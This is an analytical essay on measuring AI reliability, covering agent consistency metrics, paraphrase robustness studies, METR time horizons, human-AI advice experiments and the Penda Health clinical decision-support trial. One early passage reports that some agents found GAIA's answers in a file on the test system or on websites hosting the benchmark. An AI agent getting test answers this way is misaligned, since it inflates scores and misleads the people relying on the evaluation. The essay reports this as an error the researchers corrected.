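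The version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for the machine-learning conference ICML covers 15 models and concludes that they have become "only slightly more reliable" in two years. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists what changed after the preprint. The new models are clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no more reliable on the GAIA benchmark.

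The researchers also corrected two of their own mistakes. Some agents had been able to find GAIA's answers, either in a file on the test system or on websites that host the benchmark. The preprint also used a different formula for outcome consistency, 1 − s²/(p(1 − p)), where s² is the sample variance of the results. With five runs, unless they all agree, s² is always 1.25 times p(1 − p), so the formula gives −0.25, which the software replaced with 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded twice.

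This matters for the claim that consistency is low. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, give a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. On the corrected leaderboard the range is 0.55 to 0.87. The models and the test system changed as well, so the formula may not explain the whole difference. These are four of the 15 agents on that leaderboard:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
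|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has discrimination barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which results to check. A company that can check only some results might well prefer the agent with 74.6% accuracy.

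### Can reliability be separated from accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise the score. They argue that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like A and B in the invoice example. Separate measures make sense for a developer who wants to know what to fix.

Outcome consistency can also be high for an agent that usually fails, because failing a task every time counts as perfectly consistent. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, well above the 0.55 of an agent that is three times as accurate. Consistent failure can be useful if the user knows which tasks to keep away from the agent, but a score of 0.80 does not show that the agent is dependable. pass^5 avoids this problem, since an agent that always fails scores 0, but it again combines accuracy and consistency in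 one score.

Reliability is also not fully separate from accuracy. Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. Part of this correlation comes from the Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as confidence. An agent that stated its true overall success rate as its confidence on every task would score 0.75 for predictability at 50% accuracy, 0.84 at 80% and 0.95 at 95%.

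Whether reliability "lags" accuracy depends partly on the scale. From the least accurate agent in the table to the one with 74.6%, accuracy rises by 58 percentage points and reliability by only 0.18. But the weaker agent already had a reliability of 0.69, so reliability had less room to improve. The error rate falls by 70% (from 83.3% to 25.4%), while the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by 58% (from 0.31 to 0.13). By this measure, reliability still improves less, but the gap is much smaller.

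Rabanser and colleagues write in their blog post that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if reliability kept rising at a constant rate. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering as a separate concern if accuracy were high enough. For high-stakes autonomous work, they put the necessary accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

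A reviewer on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of scientific papers, praises the preprint's approach but objects to the equal weights in the overall score, since a bank would care far more about a wrong payment than about varying costs. The reviewer also asks whether some of the twelve measures are correlated, which would make the overall score count the same property twice, and worries that one model's errors are rated for severity by another model. These objections apply mostly to the overall scores, and the results for single measures, such as accuracy with reworded instructions, are easier to interpret.

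### Asking the same question in other words

Every user rewords questions without thinking about it. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. The models gave their most likely answer each time, so chance had little effect on the results.

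Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but individual answers changed much more. The researchers compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all the wordings. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small model, these differed on 23.1% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Its accuracy was exactly the same by either method because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. The highest mismatch rate, 23.3%, came from an even smaller model on mathematics problems.

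Larger models did better. This table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Right on the original wording | Most common result differs from the original | Right on some wordings and wrong on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 90.8% | 5.7% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 3.1% | 15.1% |

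GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the original problems, but on about one problem in seven its success depended on the wording. Some of this may be because the rewording changed the meaning of the question. This probably happened in a few cases, since people who checked samples of the rewordings agreed with the automatic checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The mismatch rates on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, should be read differently because "not attempted" counts as a separate result there. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% but got only about 1% of the questions right, so nearly all its changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

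Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own rewordings before answering, and report that this improved performance for six of seven models. The share of right answers rose, but mostly because the models declined to answer less often, and some made many more errors. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% right and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% right and 68.2% wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, GPT-3.5 did much worse with the rewordings.

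In October 2026 the same group published a more detailed analysis, with six benchmarks and more than twenty models. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, calculate for each question the share of wordings that a model answers correctly, which they call its accessibility (A). The average of A over all questions is the model's accuracy on a randomly worded question. If a user asks in k different wordings,

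Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@k and Reliable@k are pass@k and pass^k with new wordings instead of identical repeats. For two wordings, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average of A. So if two models have the same average, the one that succeeds more often on at least one wording must succeed less often on both.

Four models had accuracies on GSM8K within 2.8 points of one another, but the share of problems they solved in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average, but LLaMA-3 scored 10.0 points higher when a model had to answer all five wordings of a question correctly, and 9.3 points lower when one correct answer was enough.

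Such reversals are common but usually small. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models differently in 53% of cases. Both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. Across all the models, ranking by accuracy gave a similar order to ranking by the share of questions solved in every wording. A user choosing between a strong model and a weak one can therefore rely on accuracy, but consistency also matters when the models are only a few points apart.

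The October study also tested whether repeating a question word for word reveals as much inconsistency as rewording it. In 11 of 12 comparisons, it revealed less. Qwen-3 8B, for example, gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of identical repeats on TruthfulQA but in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. A model that passes five identical runs may still fail when a second customer words the same request differently. Neither study used real users' wordings, which could vary more than GPT-4.1-mini's, and most of the models were small or old by the standards of autumn 2026.

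*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between accuracy and consistency differed between larger and smaller models. The study gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five others. Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent.

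The researchers found it hard to explain why the most consistent small models were also the most often wrong. One possible explanation is that some models always chose the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time. In the researchers' table, six of the models have almost identical scores on each benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, which is what this behavior would produce.

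The correlation among larger models is good evidence that better models tend to be more consistent, at least on multiple-choice questions. It does not conflict with the October study, which also found that accuracy and consistency usually go together across a wide range of models but don't always do so when models are close. Agents may be different. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. An agent with a browser can approach a task in hundreds of ways, while a multiple-choice question offers only four answers.

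### The price of a higher success rate

The research organisation METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it has a given chance of success, such as 50% or 80%. METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it, not the time the model takes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the horizon by a factor of about eleven. OpenAI's older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5 but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. Opus 4.5's large lead at 50% had therefore disappeared at 80%, though the five-minute difference is too small to call either model more reliable.

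If the model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The actual figure is much lower, so length cannot be the only reason it fails. The model must also fail on many short tasks, presumably because they require something it does badly. Dividing a long job into half-hour pieces would not remove those failures.

Users often need a success rate above 80%. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, and if we extend it for Opus 4.5, the horizon falls to about 7 minutes at 90% and 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is too far from the measured values to take literally, but it shows how quickly the horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises.

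Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain. METR thought the upper limit of more than 20 hours for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was probably noise, because its tests included few long tasks. In January 2026 it expanded the tests from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the range. Newer models have much longer 50% horizons, so the two figures for Opus 4.5 are better evidence of how much a stricter standard shortens the horizon than of what models can do now.

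A model with an 80% time horizon of half an hour could solve each half-hour task four times out of five, or it could solve 80% of them every time and the rest never. A user would need the results of repeated runs for each task to know which.

### People are inconsistent too

A defender of language models could reply that people would also fail many of these tests. A doctor who is tired on Friday may read the same X-ray differently than on Monday, and nobody expects a lawyer to give advice in exactly the same words twice.

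Good evidence for this comes from fingerprint examiners, whose decisions can send people to prison. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiners had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners changed about one in ten of their firm decisions. They repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger, and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers.

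Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", a milder inconsistency than switching from one firm answer to the opposite. The examiners also repeated none of the four false matches they had made the first time. Four cases are very few, but they illustrate that inconsistency can be useful when it corrects a mistake.

These results weaken the argument that models are unreliable simply because their answers vary, but they don't show that models are as consistent as people. Qwen-3 8B contradicted itself in 6.6% of identical repeats, a lower rate than the examiners' 10%, but it was answering general questions while they were comparing prints, some of them blurred or incomplete. The examiners could also choose "inconclusive" as a third option, which gave them another way to change their minds.

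A fair comparison would test people and models repeatedly on the same cases. Rabanser, Faghih, Lunardi and their colleagues ran their repeated tests only on models. So did Tang, who designed the brainteasers to be trivially easy for people but did not formally test people on them.

Testing people this way is slower because they may remember their earlier answers. Researchers could hide the repeated cases among new ones and wait several months, as with the fingerprints. Even two rounds would be informative. If a group of doctors and a model both average 90%, the share of cases each gets right both times could be as high as 90%, or about 81% if every case is equally uncertain. Rewording the case notes in the second round would also show whether doctors are less easily misled than the model by a change of wording.

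## Evidence from use: people with and without the model

Most people who consult a language model describe a problem, read the reply and decide what to do. A benchmark measures how good the reply is when somebody has written a complete description of the problem. It doesn't measure whether users would describe the problem as completely themselves, or whether they would recognise a good reply and act on it.

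*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) compares how well people assess medical symptoms with and without an assigned language model. Doctors wrote ten short scenarios about people with symptoms and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The participants, 1,298 members of the British public, imagined themselves as the patient, named conditions that could explain the symptoms and chose what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine.

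| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Participants without one | 47.0% | No significant difference from those with a model |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% of its conversations, partly because participants left out details. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer.

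All three models date from 2024, and a newer one might prompt users to say where the pain is. More medical knowledge would help little, since the models already identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. The participants were also healthy people working from a written scenario, whereas someone with gallstones would know where the pain was.

Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper test, in which another language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so a developer who tested only with them would have greatly overestimated how well the public would do.

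### When the advice is wrong

Bean's participants often failed to benefit from good advice. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how readily people accept bad advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

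In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o on the same screen. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to GPT-4o got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

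ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026) reports that people in the Wharton research accepted wrong answers from the AI 80% of the time. That figure counts only puzzles for which participants had opened the chat, which they did about half the time. They followed wrong advice on about 42% of all puzzles for which GPT-4o would have given a wrong answer. Many would have made the same mistake without the AI, since the wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first. Overall, the wrong advice raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points, from 54.2% to 68.5%.

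These results also allow a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be to help such users. If it is right in a share r of cases and people behave as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be

71.0% × r + 31.5% × (1 − r)

This is higher than the 45.8% that people achieved alone if r is above about 36%. In the experiment r was about 50%, so access to the chatbot raised average accuracy to about 51%. If r were 95%, users would get about 69% right, far less than the chatbot alone, because people in the experiment often didn't ask it. People would probably consult a chatbot that accurate more often, but they might also check its answers less.

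Participants with access to the AI were more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. After opening the chat, they rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for participants without the rewards and feedback. On puzzles with wrong advice, they got 46% right, compared with 31% for the other group, but they got 64% right when they worked without AI. Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. In ordinary use, people seldom learn immediately that an answer was wrong.

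ETV Bharat also covers a French and Italian study, in which access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%. The article doesn't mention that the researchers deliberately chose questions the AI would get wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers expected such details to be largely missing from online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In all but the first experiment, participants saw recorded wrong answers from this model. Anyone who followed the advice was bound to be wrong, so the fall in accuracy mainly shows how many people followed it, not how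 often AI misleads people in general. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five.

The published percentages also come from different groups of participants. The accuracy figures combine several experiments, but only one experiment measured confidence. In that experiment, among participants with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 28% to 10%, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. ETV Bharat reports a larger fall, from 44% to 3%, which comes from an earlier experiment.

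Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used wrong advice to rule out the explanation that participants were sensibly relying on a good adviser. But the participants didn't know the advice was wrong, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has a good reason to replace "I don't know" with its answer. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right.

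In the fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", and they were reminded of this at every question. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published results.

| Money at stake | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 41% | 32% | Loss of 3 cents |
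| AI available | 16% | 8% | 76% | Loss of 36 cents |

Participants with money at stake asked the AI for advice less often than others who had the AI, and said "I don't know" more often. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as it does in Google's AI Overviews.

Neither group of researchers tested the same wrong advice from a human adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards another person's opinion. This suggests that people might resist a human adviser more, but those studies used different tasks. Nave, quoted by ETV Bharat, contrasts cognitive surrender with using a calculator, where "human reasoning stays in charge". That may overstate how carefully people use calculators, since many students also accepted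 absurd results from the rigged calculator.

### A tool that checks clinicians' work

An AI can also comment on a decision after a person has made it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which runs in the background while a clinician types notes. It sends the notes to GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow comes with advice the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge, but she still makes the decision.

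*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Within each clinic, Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to the AI tool. A panel of 108 physicians then used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published reductions.

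| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Bean's participants did no better with any of three models, including GPT-4o, than people using a search engine. Penda also used GPT-4o, but the users there were trained clinicians, and the software sent the model the notes automatically, so they didn't have to know what to ask.

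The way Penda introduced the tool also mattered. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians who had the tool and stayed at 40% among the others, whose warnings the software recorded but did not show. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted this change.

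The size of the effect is uncertain. The physicians judged only the notes, and a tool that prompts for missing details can improve the notes more than it improves the care. This may be why the reduction was largest for medical history. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict (κ between 0.22 and 0.29), though random disagreement would normally make a difference look smaller rather than create one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

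It is also unclear whether patients benefited. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call.

The randomised Kenyan trial that Sumant Ranji cites tested the same tool, which cost 4 cents per patient. The trial covered nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 Penda clinics, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes. AI support improved diagnoses and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures, which included deaths and symptoms that had not gone away.

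Pkhakadze (2026) calls the result a "reality check" in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care*. That title goes further than the evidence, because a trial that is too small can miss a real benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR, in a report published by WEMU, that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

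### People as the real alternative

A patient who doesn't see a clinician with AI Consult will usually see one without it. By the physicians' standard, more than half of the visits without the tool included a treatment error. If Penda refused to use any tool that ever gave bad advice, its patients would continue to face those errors. Korom and colleagues estimate that using the tool in all 400,000 annual visits would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 of them and treatment errors in about 29,000.

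NPR reported that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow warning prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and she says she would have sent the boy home without the warning. One case cannot show how often the tool helps, especially since warnings that waste a clinician's time rarely reach the news. But it shows that waiting for a perfect tool can also harm patients.

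Suppose a tool prevents 30 serious errors a year and causes 5 new ones. Rejecting it would mean 25 more people are harmed each year. The errors it causes still feel worse than the ones it prevents, because the five people it harms would have been fine without it. Doctors accept similar trade-offs when they recommend an operation that occasionally kills a healthy patient, if the benefit is much larger and there is no safer way to get it.

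This argument is good, but it requires comparing whole ways of working on the target tasks. For Penda, that means comparing clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, in the same clinics and over the same weeks. Such a comparison includes the time clinicians spend reading warnings, the bad advice they reject and any errors they stop looking for because they expect the tool to find them. Comparing GPT-4o's examination score with a clinician's would miss all of this.

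Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that tests of AI alone measure something different from tests of people working with AI. They recommend cheap benchmarks for a first screening, simulated users while developers are improving a system, and real participants before anyone relies on it. They warn that simulated users probably underrepresent human biases, tiredness and emotions. This is consistent with the gap between Bean's simulated patients and real participants. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that making an AI more accurate can worsen its users' results, because users find it harder to predict when the AI will fail.

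Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that tests with people are slow and expensive. Their wider aim is to steer developers away from replacing workers, but readers who don't share that aim can still accept their point about measurement. A company that plans to let a model work alone should test it alone, but on the actual job, including what happens when the model gets stuck.

Current practice may not be the only alternative to a language model. Around 2020, Penda introduced simple rule-based reminders, alongside other efforts to improve care. Within a year, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. The rules covered only some common conditions, which is why Penda later turned to language models. But a hospital that has never tried such reminders should also compare a model with them, since the model could improve on current practice and still do worse than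 the reminders.

### How many cases it takes

The most demanding claim about a system is that it almost never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. For large n, the result is approximately

p = 3/n

This is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a perfect record would have been less than 5%.

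| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then require about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000. The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the cases are a random sample of the target tasks. If the testers notice only half of the failures, the limit when they observe none doubles to 6/n. Thirty cases in a thousand different wordings each are not 30,000 independent cases, and tests on 30,000 ordinary colds provide no evidence about performance on rare heart defects.

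The argument from the real alternative doesn't require a nearly perfect tool, but it does require evidence that one way of working is better than another. Suppose the failure rates are p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

It takes about 4,700 cases in each group to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, and about 148,000 to distinguish 0.9% from 1%, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference.

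This formula helps explain Mateen's figure of 139,000 people. If 2% of patients had a treatment failure without the tool, a trial with 5,000 patients on each side could reliably detect a fall to 1.3%, but not a smaller improvement. A trial with 139,000 patients in total could detect a fall to about 1.8%. A tool that prevented one treatment failure in ten would be well worth 4 cents per patient, but a trial of 10,000 would probably miss its effect.

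Trials often need even more cases because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician sees m patients and the correlation between the results of any two of them is ρ, the required number is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the study by Korom and colleagues, clinicians typically saw about 400 patients each. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the multiplier about 5, which raises the 4,700 cases on each side to about 23,000. Recruiting more clinicians with fewer patients each would be a better use of the same number of visits.

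Researchers need fewer cases if they count something more common than treatment failures. Korom and colleagues could detect a difference with 5,666 rated visits because a third to a half of visits contained an error. But they had to assume that fewer errors in the notes mean healthier patients. A clinic could reasonably introduce a cheap tool on this evidence and keep counting rare harms afterwards, when it is used for many more patients.

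Newly qualified doctors do not have to handle 30,000 cases without error, but it is reasonable to ask more of a model, because it could repeat the same mistake in every clinic. Wide use also makes the evidence quicker to collect. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so it could observe 30,000 in about a month if somebody checked the results.

### When the model changes

Strictly speaking, the count of clean cases restarts at zero when the company updates its model, since the new version may fail where the old one didn't. At 1,000 visits a day, Penda could show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 before most updates arrive. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take more than eight years.

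AI Consult is designed so that Penda can easily replace GPT-4o with another model. Korom and colleagues point out that more capable models had appeared by the time they wrote, and a newer one would probably give better advice. But it might not fit as well into the clinic's work. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinicians found it hard to change a plan they had already explained to the patient, and models that reason for longer would have answered too late. Penda had also adjusted the instructions until GPT-4o gave red warnings at about the right rate. With the same instructions, a more thorough model might give so many warnings that clinicians stopped reading them.

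Some of the old evidence is still useful after an update. For example, Penda's experience with coaching will probably apply to the next model. The background recording that Korom and colleagues used for the comparison group also makes it easy to test a new model. The clinic can send the same notes to both models, show clinicians only the old model's warnings, and have physicians review the cases where the two disagree.

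Comparing an old and a new model on the same patients takes fewer cases than comparing them on different patients. Suppose the old model fails in 1% of cases, and the new one corrects 0.7% of all cases but makes new mistakes in 0.2%, so that it fails in 0.5%. Detecting this improvement takes about 2,800 cases with the same patients, compared with 4,700 for each model with different patients.

Background testing measures only the quality of the warnings, so the clinic still has to find out how clinicians respond to them. It could give the new model to half of its clinicians first, as Penda did with the original tool. The clinic would also need the old model to stay available in case the new one turned out worse, and the company that runs the old model usually decides that.
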